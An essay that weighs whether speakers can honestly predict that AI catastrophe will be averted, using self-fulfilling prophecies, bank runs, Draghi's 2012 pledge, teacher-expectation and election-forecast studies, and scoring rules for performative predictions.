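The optimist's case is better if the speech would really help. Suppose that a speaker gives humanity a 60% chance of success if the public believes a confident prediction, and a 30% chance if the public doesn't. The speaker also thinks there is a 40% chance that the public will believe it. These numbers are invented, but they are generous to the optimist, since belief doubles the chance of success. The speaker's credence in success, on making the speech, should be:

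0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 24% + 18% = 42%

If the chance of success is 30% without the speech, the speech raises it by 12 percentage points, to 42%. But a speaker who says "we will succeed" still thinks failure is more likely, at 58%. By Marsili's test, the speaker is lying, because they don't believe what they are saying even after taking the speech's effect into account.

In this example, being more persuasive would raise the speaker's credence in success, but never enough to make the flat prediction sincere. If *q* is the chance that the public believes the speaker, the credence is 30% + 30% × *q*, which passes 50% only when *q* is more than two-thirds. Even a speaker who is certain to persuade everyone reaches only 60%, less than the 66% that Marušić considers too low for a flat assertion. Those who believed the speech would then think success close to certain when its actual chance was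 60%.

Wanting the speech to persuade people doesn't justify ignoring the 30% case, because the speaker can hope to persuade them without expecting to. If the speaker later sees that the public is convinced, the speaker can honestly say that the chance is now 60%. That would be a new statement based on new evidence, and it would not change what the speaker believed during the speech.

If humanity does succeed, a speaker who takes that as proof that the optimism worked will usually be wrong. If the same speech were given in a hundred cases with the same odds, 42 would end in success on average. In 18 of those, the public never believed the speaker. In the other 24, the public did believe the speaker, but half of those would have ended in success anyway, because the chance was already 30% without the speech. So the speech made the difference in 12 of the 42 successes.

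The speaker would also be no more honest in the 42 cases than in the 58, because they would have said the same words with the same credence in all of them. Promises are similar. If a borrower promises to repay a loan while planning to disappear, but later changes their mind and repays it, they have kept a dishonest promise. A smoker who sincerely promises to quit and then relapses has broken a promise but did not lie. Marušić makes the corresponding point about belief with the example of someone who decides to have an espresso just before the machine breaks down. Their belief that they would have one is the same as it would have been if the machine had worked.

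### If the audience knew why

Under the test of publicity that the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed in *Lying* (1978), a person who means to deceive others must be able to defend the plan openly to reasonable people, including those it would deceive. A simple way to apply this test to the optimist is to ask whether the confidence would still work if listeners knew why the speaker was projecting it. The smoker's promise passes easily, because it still means something even if the family knows the statistics and knows that the smoker says "I won't smoke anymore" partly to strengthen their own resolve.

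The speaker with a credence of 42% does not pass. If listeners found out that the speaker expected failure and was sounding confident to make them confident, they would have no reason to be confident. They would almost certainly not believe the prediction, and the chance of success would return to about 30%. The benefit depends on keeping the audience ignorant, as with the "noble lie" in Plato's *Republic*. To get citizens to accept their places in the city, the rulers tell them that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into their souls.

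Bok does accept some deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars, provided the public has been able to debate and agree to them beforehand. Drivers who know about unmarked cars still slow down, because any car might be one. A defender of optimism might propose that the public likewise agree to let leaders sound more confident about AI than they are, but listeners who knew that leaders always sounded confident would learn nothing from their confidence.

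A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that lowering the chance of failure by 12 percentage points justifies a lie. If failure means the deaths of about 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, the speech saves 96 million lives in expectation. Anyone who would lie to save one person from the Gestapo should find it hard to dismiss this argument. But a consequentialist who makes it admits that the speech is dishonest, and the argument works only if the numbers are right.

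The calculation could easily be wrong, because it assumes that a speech nobody believes does no harm. If the public realizes the confidence is false, it may also ignore the speaker's later warnings. Suppose this lowers the chance of success from 30% to 10%. The overall chance of success with the speech is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, the same as with silence.

Honest speech may also work as well as the lie. Suppose a candid account of the odds raises the chance of success from 30% to only 45% if the public believes it, half the improvement that the confident prediction brings. But suppose the public is 80% likely to believe it, because the speaker is not asking for much faith. The chance of success is then 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%, the same as with the lie. Nobody knows whether candor would be twice as credible. But Bok thinks people should look for a truthful alternative before they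 consider lying, and warns that those who lie tend to overrate the good it will do. A speaker who wants to sound inspiring, or whose company benefits from public confidence, is badly placed to estimate these numbers alone.

### Four ways to say it

A speaker who doubts success can do more than feign confidence or stay silent. The table compares four wordings for a speaker who puts the chance of success at 42%.

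| Wording | What the speaker claims | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will solve this" | Success is coming | No, if hearers take it as a forecast |
| "We can solve this" | Success is possible | Yes, but it is vague about the odds |
| "We are resolved to solve this" | A particular group has decided to work for success | Yes, if the group really has decided |
| "The odds are poor and effort improves them" | Failure is likelier, and work would help | Yes, if the speaker believes both parts |

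"We can" is the easiest to say to a crowd. It replaces the thought "I cannot", which Price believed stops people from trying. But it would be just as true at a credence of 2% as at 42%, so a donor or voter learns very little from it. It may also suggest that success is up to us in Marušić's sense, and that humanity can fail only by giving up. A speaker who thinks the technical problem may be impossible to solve in time should say so.

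Saying "we are resolved to" avoids predicting success, but it is true only if the group shares the resolve. It is true of a research team that has reorganized its work around the problem, but not of an industry in which half the companies are racing ahead. It also sounds weaker than "we will". Marušić thinks that people who say "I intend to, but I will probably fail" express less than a full intention. One speaker can't have a full intention, though, about an outcome that depends on thousands of other people.

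"The odds are poor and effort improves them" gives listeners the most information. Someone deciding whether to fund AI safety mainly needs to know how much difference the money would make, and only the second half of the sentence is about that. That half must also be true, and a speaker who privately thinks effort is useless would be as dishonest in saying it as in predicting success. Some listeners will remember only that the odds are poor, and may give up. A speaker with a credence of 42% could fairly say "worse than even", which is more accurate than "poor" and less discouraging.

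The candid wording could produce much of the 30-point gain in the example if the gain comes from people working harder because they think their work matters, but it will lose most of the gain if that comes only from people feeling sure of success. Philosophers cannot determine which is closer to the truth by analyzing promises, because the answer depends on how audiences behave.

These wordings also work well together. The head of an AI company could say, "The odds are worse than even, effort improves them, and we will not release our next system until outside testers have examined it." The word "will" then applies only to something the company can decide.

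## Bank runs and a central banker's promise

Depositors and investors act on their beliefs quickly and with their own money, so finance offers better evidence than philosophy about how audiences respond to confidence. The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" also comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which opens with the example of a bank.

In Merton's parable, the president of the flourishing Last National Bank arrives at work one Wednesday in 1932 and finds two dozen factory workers lined up at the tellers' windows, although their employers don't usually pay them until Saturday. They have heard a rumor that the bank is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns. The rumor is false, but the sight of the line brings more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent.

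Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in a new way that makes it true. In everyday use, the belief need not start out false. Merton insists that it must, because otherwise whoever spread the rumor could point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along, even though the bank would have survived for years without the rumor.

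Merton's main examples are of beliefs that lead to bad outcomes. An anxious student worries instead of studying and fails, and two nations that think war is inevitable arm against each other until they fight. The self-fulfilling defense instead needs a confident belief that brings about something good.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explain how a rumor can make a bank fail even if its loans are good. Banks lend for long periods but let depositors withdraw at any time, so a bank that could eventually repay everyone may be unable to repay them all today.

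Suppose, to illustrate the model, that a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. Its loans will bring in $110 if it holds them for a year, but only $70 if it sells them all at once. Depositors who wait share whatever is left at the end of the year. If ten people need their money now for ordinary reasons, the bank sells a seventh of its loans to pay them. The rest of the loans bring in about $94, so the 90 people who waited get about $1.05 each. That is more than the $1 they could have withdrawn, so they were right to wait.

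Now suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank pays people in order of arrival, so the first 70 get $1 each and the last 30 get nothing. A depositor has a 70% chance of getting $1 by joining the line and no chance by waiting. So each depositor is right to run, even though together they end up with $70 instead of $110.

Economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by acting differently while the others don't. Both are also fixed points in the sense used earlier, because when depositors all expect one of these outcomes, they act in ways that bring it about. Almost anything can shift depositors from one to the other. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a negative government forecast and even sunspots.

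Confidence has the most effect when there are two stable outcomes like these. In the example, a depositor does better by waiting as long as no more than 17 others withdraw. A speaker who lowers the number of withdrawals that depositors expect from 25 to 15 saves the bank, and nobody has to keep reassuring them afterward, because their new belief is accurate. But lowering the number from 90 to 40 achieves nothing, since every depositor still does better by withdrawing.

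It also matters what people are confident about. A manager who convinces every depositor that the loans are sound may still fail to stop the run, because depositors who trust the loans will run anyway if they expect others to. Similarly, James's train passengers were each brave enough to resist the robbers, but didn't because each feared the others wouldn't back him up.

Diamond and Dybvig's remedies give depositors a reason to wait even if they expect others to withdraw. A bank can announce that it will stop paying after, for example, 15 withdrawals. Everyone else is then sure to get more than $1 by waiting, but if 20 people need cash that day, five of them go without. Government deposit insurance is better because if the government promises to make good every deposit, and can raise taxes to do it, waiting is the best choice whatever anyone else does. Nobody runs, so the promise "will not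 need to be fulfilled". A private insurer cannot levy taxes, so it has to hold reserves before anyone will believe its promise.

The historical record fits this fairly well. Merton reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after Congress introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average fell to 28 a year. Some of the improvement probably came because the crash had already closed many of the weakest banks. Merton, whose main subject was racial prejudice, concluded that changing institutions does far more to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy than appealing to people's good sense.

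Confidence cannot make bad loans good. Diamond and Dybvig's model assumes that the loans carry no risk, and they contrast it with the economist Irving Fisher's older view that depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes. If the loans will bring in only $60 even after a year, the depositors have lost $40 between them, whatever they believe. A manager who persuades some of them to stay only shifts the loss onto those who trusted the manager.

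### Draghi's promise

Governments can suffer a similar run. Suppose a country owes €1 trillion and can afford at most €50 billion a year in interest. If lenders trust it and charge 3%, it owes €30 billion a year and can pay. If they fear a default and charge 7%, its yearly interest rises towards €70 billion as it replaces old loans with new ones, until it cannot pay. In both cases, the lenders' expectation helps bring about the outcome they expected. Miller and Zhang, in *Saving the Euro*, apply this logic to the crisis that began in 2010 among countries that use the euro. A country with its own currency has a central bank that can create money and buy the government's bonds. Spain and Italy instead relied on the European Central Bank (ECB), which investors doubted would do this for them.

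In 2010, Italy and Spain borrowed at rates less than one percentage point above those of the safest borrowers, according to Foco Económico's *Self-fullfilling Profecies in Sovereign Debt Markets*. By the summer of 2012, the gap exceeded five points. Spain's ten-year rate reached a record 7.6%, and BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that investors generally considered anything above 7% unsustainable.

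On July 26, Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, told investors in London that within its mandate the ECB was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro", and added, "And believe me, it will be enough" (Draghi, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*, 2012). Spain's ten-year rate fell back to 7% that day. On August 2 he said the ECB might buy bonds, but gave no details. On September 6 the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a program under which it could buy government bonds with one to three years left to run. It set no limit on purchases in advance, but a country had to apply and accept conditions on its economic policy.

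*ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2018) has probably the most careful estimate of the effect. It measures how far interest rates moved from the day before each announcement to the day after. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Announcement | Italy, 2-year | Italy, 10-year | Spain, 2-year | Spain, 10-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
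| July 26: "whatever it takes" | −1.16 | −0.48 | −1.13 | −0.63 |
| August 2: bond purchases possible | −0.64 | +0.11 | −0.98 | +0.12 |
| September 6: program announced | −0.21 | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Total | −2.01 | −0.83 | −2.48 | −1.29 |

About half of each fall came with the London speech, before anyone had announced a program. The true effect may be larger than the totals, because investors had probably begun to expect some action before July 26 and kept revising their expectations between the three dates. Rates also kept falling after that. Six months after the speech, Italy's ten-year rate had gone from 6% to 4.2% and Spain's from 7.5% to 5.1%, according to *In the beginning was the Verb*, by the asset manager LFDE. The ECB had bought no bonds under the program by then, or by the time Krishnamurthy and his colleagues published their study.

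The bond market's reaction on August 2 suggests that Draghi did more than cheer investors up. The Local reported that the markets were unimpressed that day because he called the euro "irreversible" but offered nothing concrete. However, he had also said that any purchases would focus on shorter-term bonds, and Bruegel's *The bond market consequences of Mr Draghi* points out that only short-term rates fell. A general improvement in mood should have lowered ten-year rates too, so investors seem to have been working out which bonds the ECB was likely to buy.

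The ECB had already bought bonds under a program that began in 2010, and by February 2012 it held €219.5 billion of them. Two-year rates in Italy and Spain also fell by about two points around the time the ECB announced these earlier measures, but Bruegel's *the ECB’s power on Spanish and Italian bond yields* (2012) found that rates started rising again within a few months of each one. The later promise, which had no limit, had a longer-lasting effect than more than €200 billion of purchases. The bank example suggests a reason for this. If a rescuer offers the bank $10, its cash rises to $80 and depositors still have reason to race for it. A rescuer who guarantees the missing $30 removes the reason to run and may never have to pay. Draghi himself thought the most important difference between the two programs was the conditions on governments.

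### Panic or weak public finances?

Economists disagree about how far the crisis was self-fulfilling. De Grauwe and Ji (2012), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone*, found that a significant part of the rise in rates for Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain in 2010 and 2011 was unrelated to growth in those countries' debts, and they attribute it to self-fulfilling pessimism. Della Posta (2017), in *Reconsidering the economic and political reasons of the euro area crisis*, sets out a related argument, that some countries outside the euro with similar debts or trade deficits escaped attack. The opposing view, set out in a VoxEU column, is that rates would stay down only if governments dealt with the underlying problems of public finances, trade imbalances and lost competitiveness.

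Draghi accepted part of each explanation. He told reporters that much of the euro area was in a "bad equilibrium" of self-fulfilling expectations, and that countries had got there through "policy mistakes" (Draghi and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, 2012).

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. If the imaginary country could afford €80 billion a year in interest, a panic that pushed its rate to 7% would not make it default. If it could afford only €20 billion, it would default even at 3%. Expectations decide the outcome only when the country can afford to pay 3% but not 7%, and weak public finances put it in that position.

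The fall in rates does not show how much of the crisis was panic, because investors would also lend at low rates to a bankrupt government if they expected somebody else to pay its debts. Krishnamurthy and his colleagues do not try to separate self-fulfilling fears of default from the rest, but they do estimate why rates fell. On average across Italy, Spain and Portugal and both bond programs, they attribute 37% of the fall to lower default risk and 50% to the repair of a market in which too few investors were able or willing to hold these bonds. They attribute only 13% to reduced fear that a country would leave the euro, which was the fear Draghi had stressed, so he seems to have been only partly right about why his promise worked.

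### Whether Draghi was honest

Draghi's "whatever it takes" was a commitment, and his "it will be enough" was a forecast. The ECB could back the commitment because it can create euros without limit. But the ECB's Governing Council, not Draghi alone, makes such decisions, and on July 26 it had not yet approved a program.

Accounts differ on how well Draghi had prepared. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, recalled in an interview that the pledge was "totally impromptu" and that Draghi "had no plan" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Leaked Geithner Files, as Quoted by Peter Spiegel*). Reuters, relying mostly on anonymous officials, called the speech a gamble and reported that Draghi was "in no position to guarantee" the promise. Draghi said seven years later that he had consulted others and thought deeply about the message. DW's *ECB policy u-turn* (2013) likewise describes the time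 and place as carefully chosen.

On any of these accounts, "the ECB is ready" claimed more than Draghi could be sure of. He needed the council's approval, so he was in a weaker position than Velleman's doctor, whose nurse has no say in the decision. The council did approve the program in September, with one member against, but Draghi's statement should be judged by what he had good reason to expect in July. He probably had good reason to expect the council's support, because he was its president and needed only a majority.

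The forecast is easier to defend. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Draghi privately expected the ECB's efforts to fail, and he had good reason to expect success, since investors have little to gain by betting against a buyer that cannot run out of money. He also told the audience that he did not consider the ECB an unbiased observer. By Marsili's test he was not lying, though he may well have sounded more certain than he was.

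Unlike the speaker in the previous section who privately put success at 42%, Draghi could explain what he was doing without weakening its effect. In September he told reporters that the ECB was intervening to "break" self-fulfilling expectations. Investors who heard this still had good reason to lend at lower rates, because the ECB could buy the bonds. Deposit insurance also works even though depositors know that the government insures them to keep them calm.

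### How much of this applies to AI

Draghi had the means to act and committed his institution to using them. The danger also came largely from investors' fear, so calming them removed much of it. A statement that AI catastrophe will be averted has none of these advantages.

Nobody can create solutions to the alignment problem the way a central bank creates euros. The optimistic statement about AI also commits nobody to anything. By contrast, investors could check whether the ECB followed its president's words with a program, and by September they knew which bonds it would buy and on what conditions.

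Governments and companies do have the means to make narrower promises. A government that controls the data centers on its territory can promise to shut down any used to train a powerful system without an inspection. That promise would resemble Draghi's pledge much more closely, and a government with the laws and inspectors to enforce it could make it confidently and honestly. The government would still have to be right about which systems are dangerous.

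Belief by itself also removes much less of the danger from AI than from a bank run, which depositors can prevent by leaving their money in the bank. Merton remarks that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, and predicting that AI will be safe likewise does not solve the technical problems of making it safe. Public confidence also does not stop someone who wants to use AI to design a pathogen. Hope affects these dangers only through the work it leads people to do.

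An unsafe AI system is more like the bank with $60 of loans, because reassurance doesn't fix the flaw. Depositors who withdraw early from a failing bank can save some of their money, and their withdrawals warn everyone else. Public alarm about AI can help in a similar way if it makes a company delay a release.

Other parts of the problem, such as funding and restraint among rival developers, may also have two stable outcomes. Suppose a safety laboratory needs $10 million to open, and each of ten donors will give $1 million only if they expect the other nine to give as well. If all of them are pessimistic, nobody gives, and each is right not to. A persuasive optimist might get the laboratory built. A promise to refund everyone if the total falls short might also work, and it would protect donors much as insurance protects depositors, without requiring anyone to exaggerate. Neither approach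 can guarantee that the laboratory will discover how to make AI safe.

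## Pupils expected to improve and elections expected to be won

Calming a bank run is unusually easy, because depositors only have to leave their money where it is. Averting an AI catastrophe takes work, so it matters whether confident predictions make people work harder. Psychologists have tested this on teachers, and political scientists on voters. They randomly chose which pupils to make hopeful predictions about and which election forecast each participant would see. This let them separate the effect of a prediction from the reasons for making it, which nobody can do with Draghi's speech.

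### Teachers who expected pupils to bloom

In 1965 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson gave an IQ test to the pupils of an elementary school they call Oak School. They told the teachers it was the fictitious "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and that it had identified children who could be expected to show a spurt of intellectual growth. They had picked these children at random. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reports how much the IQs of these children and of the other pupils had risen a year later.

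| Grade | Named children: average gain | Other children: average gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 (7 children) | 12.0 (48) | +15.4 |
| 2 | 16.5 (12) | 7.0 (47) | +9.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 (14) | 5.0 (40) | 0.0 |
| 4 | 5.6 (12) | 2.2 (49) | +3.4 |
| 5 | 17.4 (9) | 17.5 (26) | −0.1 |
| 6 | 10.0 (11) | 10.7 (45) | −0.7 |
| All | 12.2 (65) | 8.4 (255) | +3.8 |

Chance alone would produce an overall difference this large about twice in a hundred tries. But most of the advantage comes from the 19 named children in the first two grades. Nearly half of them gained 20 points or more, compared with a fifth of their classmates.

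Rosenthal and Jacobson suggest that younger children may be easier to change, or that teachers have heard less about them and so believe the prediction more readily. In an earlier experiment they mention, Clifford Pitt added ten points to the IQ scores that teachers saw for some fifth-grade boys and took ten points off for others. The false scores made no difference to the boys' achievement at the end of the year. Their teachers had already known them for nearly two months and had probably formed their own opinions. People who have followed the AI debate for years may be as hard to sway as those teachers.

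The IQ scores are also suspect. The psychologist Richard Snow pointed out in 1995 that the test's norms covered only scores between 60 and 160. One child's score had gone from 17 to 110 and another's from 113 to 211. When Snow left out scores outside the test's range, the effect disappeared.

When Rosenthal and Judy Evans repeated the experiment at two schools in a small Midwestern town, they found no advantage in total IQ. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), only slightly more than a third of the replications that Jussim and Harber reviewed found a clear effect. Chance alone would produce far fewer, so the effect is probably real unless many researchers left their failures unpublished.

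Estimates of the size of the teacher-expectation effect vary widely, partly because they draw on different studies. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin put it at 0.70 standard deviations in 1978, or about ten IQ points. Raudenbush (1984) put it at 0.11, or less than two points, and John Hattie's 2009 synthesis of earlier meta-analyses put it at 0.43. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, estimated a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. If half of all pupils do well, a correlation of that size means that roughly 55 to 60% of those whose teachers expect more of them will do well, against 40 to 45% of the rest.

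Jussim and Harber add that teachers' expectations may predict how pupils do mainly because the teachers have judged the pupils correctly. Likewise, if confident campaigns or companies tend to succeed, they may have been confident because their prospects were good.

### Whether the result excuses the lie

The teachers heard that certain children would bloom and that a test had identified them. The forecast came partly true in the youngest grades, but the claim about the test was false however well the children did. An expert who feigns confidence about AI likewise gives listeners false evidence, which would still be false if humanity survived.

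The researchers also could not have relied on the children's gains to justify the lie, since they ran the experiment to find out whether there would be any. Their better excuses were that they could not have tested the effect of a false expectation on teachers who knew it was false, that they said nothing bad about any child, and that they revealed the deception when they published. An optimist who misleads the public about AI is not running a controlled experiment and usually has no plan to reveal the deception afterward.

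A defender of the lie might reply that it corrected an injustice. *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015) points out that many of the pupils came from low-income Mexican families and that the school had already sorted them by how well teachers expected them to do. If teachers underrated a child, a false report of promise could have made their opinion more accurate. Rosenthal and Jacobson found that among the Mexican boys, those who looked most Mexican benefited most, and they suspected that teachers had expected the least of them. But that result comes from only seven boys, and someone who thinks an audience is too gloomy about pupils or AI can correct that with an honest opinion.

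### Voters who expected to win

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99% chance of winning. She lost, and later wondered how many people had thought the election was "in the bag". In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested whether such forecasts make people more certain of the result and less inclined to vote.

In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw that candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. A candidate projected to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. On average, participants who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%, a landslide. Across all the races, people who saw a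 chance of winning were also about 7 points more certain of the result on a 100-point scale.

The second experiment measured behavior. Researchers gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams for five rounds of a mock election. Voting cost $1 and made the voter's team more likely to win. Members of the winning team each gained $2, and members of the losing team each lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, participants saw a forecast that the researchers had generated at random. Compared with a forecast that gave their team a 50% chance of winning, turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower at 70% and 6.9 points lower at 90%. The projected share of the vote had no detectable effect on turnout.

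People also voted less when the forecast showed that their team would probably lose, and the researchers found no sign that the effect differed in strength between likely winners and likely losers. So the experiment gives some support to both the complaint that talk of certain doom discourages people and the worry that confidence makes them complacent.

Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that a game differs from an election, and the evidence from real elections is mixed. They cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. In field experiments, telephone calls that described a race as close raised turnout among the people they reached, but postcards with a similar message did not.

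The statistician Andrew Gelman collected several objections to the study in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver argued that it had shown people to be underconfident. He had a point, because participants who saw the 87% figure put the chance of victory at only 69.9% on average. But those who saw the equivalent vote share put it at 59.6%, so stating the chance of winning did make people more confident, though still less confident than the forecast justified.

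Oleg Urminsky raised a more serious objection. He and another researcher had studied the same question by asking 854 people about their voting intentions, and found no significant effect. The first experiment in *Projecting Confidence* had found no clear effect either. The paper's defenders replied that about 93% of participants in that experiment said they would vote, which left little room for a difference to show. Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing a real election.

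Complacency among a few powerful people may matter more. Westwood and colleagues cite reports that the Obama administration responded mildly to Russian interference in 2016 partly because it expected Clinton to win. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that his certainty that Clinton would win made him feel obliged to tell Congress he was reopening an investigation into her. A few executives and officials will make many of the most important decisions about AI, and false confidence could affect them in the same way.

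### Why optimism can lower effort

A standard model in political science, which Westwood and colleagues use, holds that a person votes when

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*

where *P* is the chance that their vote decides the election, *B* is the benefit of winning, *D* is their sense of civic duty and *C* is the cost of voting. Someone who is sure of the result thinks *P* is close to zero. The experiments suggest that people do not calculate *P* but have a rough sense of whether they might make a difference. In follow-up games, the number of other players made no detectable difference to how people responded to the forecasts.

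The same reasoning applies to a donor considering funding AI safety. If the donor thinks success is 95% likely, all further effort combined can add at most five percentage points, compared with up to 50 if they think success is 50% likely.

The prediction about the pupils had the opposite effect on *P*. A teacher who hears that a child is ready to make rapid progress has reason to think that extra attention will help. Teachers also have to teach the child regardless, whereas voters can stay at home and leave the election to others. "AI catastrophe will be averted" is more like the forecast of an election victory, while "Work on this problem is about to produce results" is more like what the teachers heard. Someone who thinks humanity will probably fail can still say the second honestly if they believe it.

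### Hopeful and grim messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people do more about AI risk after hearing that humanity will avert catastrophe. The closest is probably the experiment with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). Participants read a hopeful message about AI's effect on the environment, a grim one or none, and then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100.

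| Opinion | After the hopeful message | After the grim message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Compared with people who read no message, those who read a hopeful one were keener to subsidize AI, and those who read a gloomy one were keener to regulate it. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, confident optimism could weaken support for rules that might prevent a catastrophe. But the experiment measured opinions, not actions, and people may react differently to messages about extinction than to messages about energy use.

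Grim messages can raise concern, though concerned people may not donate or vote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University whose median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion. There was no comparison group, and people who attend such an event are probably more open to the subject than most. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which grim stories about AI raised concern more when they featured individual victims than when they gave statistics.

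Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilize people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. The message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found that people supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly often convinced liberals, but not conservatives, that they should worry. So the choice between hope and doom may matter less to public support than both sides assume.

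When 1,200 Americans read different emotional appeals about AI risk, fear did a lot to raise support for a pause in AI development. For regulation, conveying that the rules would work seemed even more important. This fits the comparison between teachers and voters, since people have more reason to act when they think acting will help.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can usually publish an accurate forecast even if it changes how people behave. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed the same for a forecaster of market prices.

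Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if voters expected a tie, and that each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home:

result = 60% − 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get 60% of the vote, but publishing the forecast leads some supporters to stay at home, and the candidate gets 58%. If the pollster publishes 58% instead, fewer supporters stay at home and the candidate gets 58.4%. But a forecast of 58.3% produces a result of 58.3%, so the pollster can honestly publish this fixed point.

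We can see why such a forecast exists by considering what happens as the forecast rises gradually from 0% to 100%. At 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and at 100%, it cannot be higher. If the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some point.

Finding that point is harder. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) stresses that the forecaster has to know how people will react and how many will believe the forecast. Pollsters can learn something about this from past elections, but people forecasting an AI catastrophe have no past ones to learn from.

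Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. A donor who stops giving because they expect others to give is a hermit. A company that holds back only if it expects its rivals to hold back is a tracker, like a depositor in a bank run. Among trackers, a forecast can bring about the result it describes, and the main obstacle is getting them to believe it.

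An accurate forecast can be impossible when people's response to it changes suddenly at some threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. A forecast above 50% is wrong because the government prevents the outbreak, and any lower forecast is wrong because the outbreak happens. Similarly, a warning about AI that led governments to ban a dangerous system could seem mistaken even though it had worked.

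### Why good scores can reward bad forecasts

Even a forecaster who knows the fixed point may have a reason not to announce it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats a forecast as honest if the forecaster still believes it after taking its effect into account. It then examines whether scoring rules, which grade forecasts against what happens, encourage such honesty. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. That guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

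The straight-line example from the first section shows what goes wrong. There the chance of success was 10% plus a fifth of the public's belief in it, and the fixed point was 12.5%. Suppose that the public believes whatever the forecaster says. A common proper scoring rule, the Brier score, sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The expected penalties are:

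- for a forecast of 12.5%: 0.125 × 0.875² + 0.875 × 0.125² ≈ 0.109
- for a forecast of 0%: 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0² = 0.1

The forecaster can expect a better score by announcing that failure is certain, even though this lowers the actual chance of success from 12.5% to 10% and makes the forecast ten points too low. The scoring rule rewards forecasters for making the outcome more predictable as well as for describing it accurately. If success were already very likely, the same rule would reward exaggerated optimism. Experts who care about their reputation for accuracy face a similar temptation.

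Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases like this. When there are only two outcomes, a specially designed rule can keep the errors as small as one likes, but it might require paying millions of dollars for accuracy at one probability and a few cents at another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. A better method is to keep revising the forecast to match the chance that the previous version produced, as the pollster did in moving from 60% to 58% and then 58.4%. Prediction markets in which no single trader has much influence also tend to settle near a fixed point.

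### What an honest speaker on AI can say

Simon's result may not help an optimist much, since on the straight-line curve it permits a forecast of only 12.5%. If there are several fixed points, Oesterheld and colleagues think it is better for a forecaster to choose a good one over a bad one. But the forecaster needs good evidence that the better one exists and that the audience will believe the forecast.

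Boeken and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by forecasting what will happen under each possible response. In the epidemic example, the forecaster can say that there will be a large outbreak without social distancing and none with it. Both predictions hold whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for different levels of pollution.

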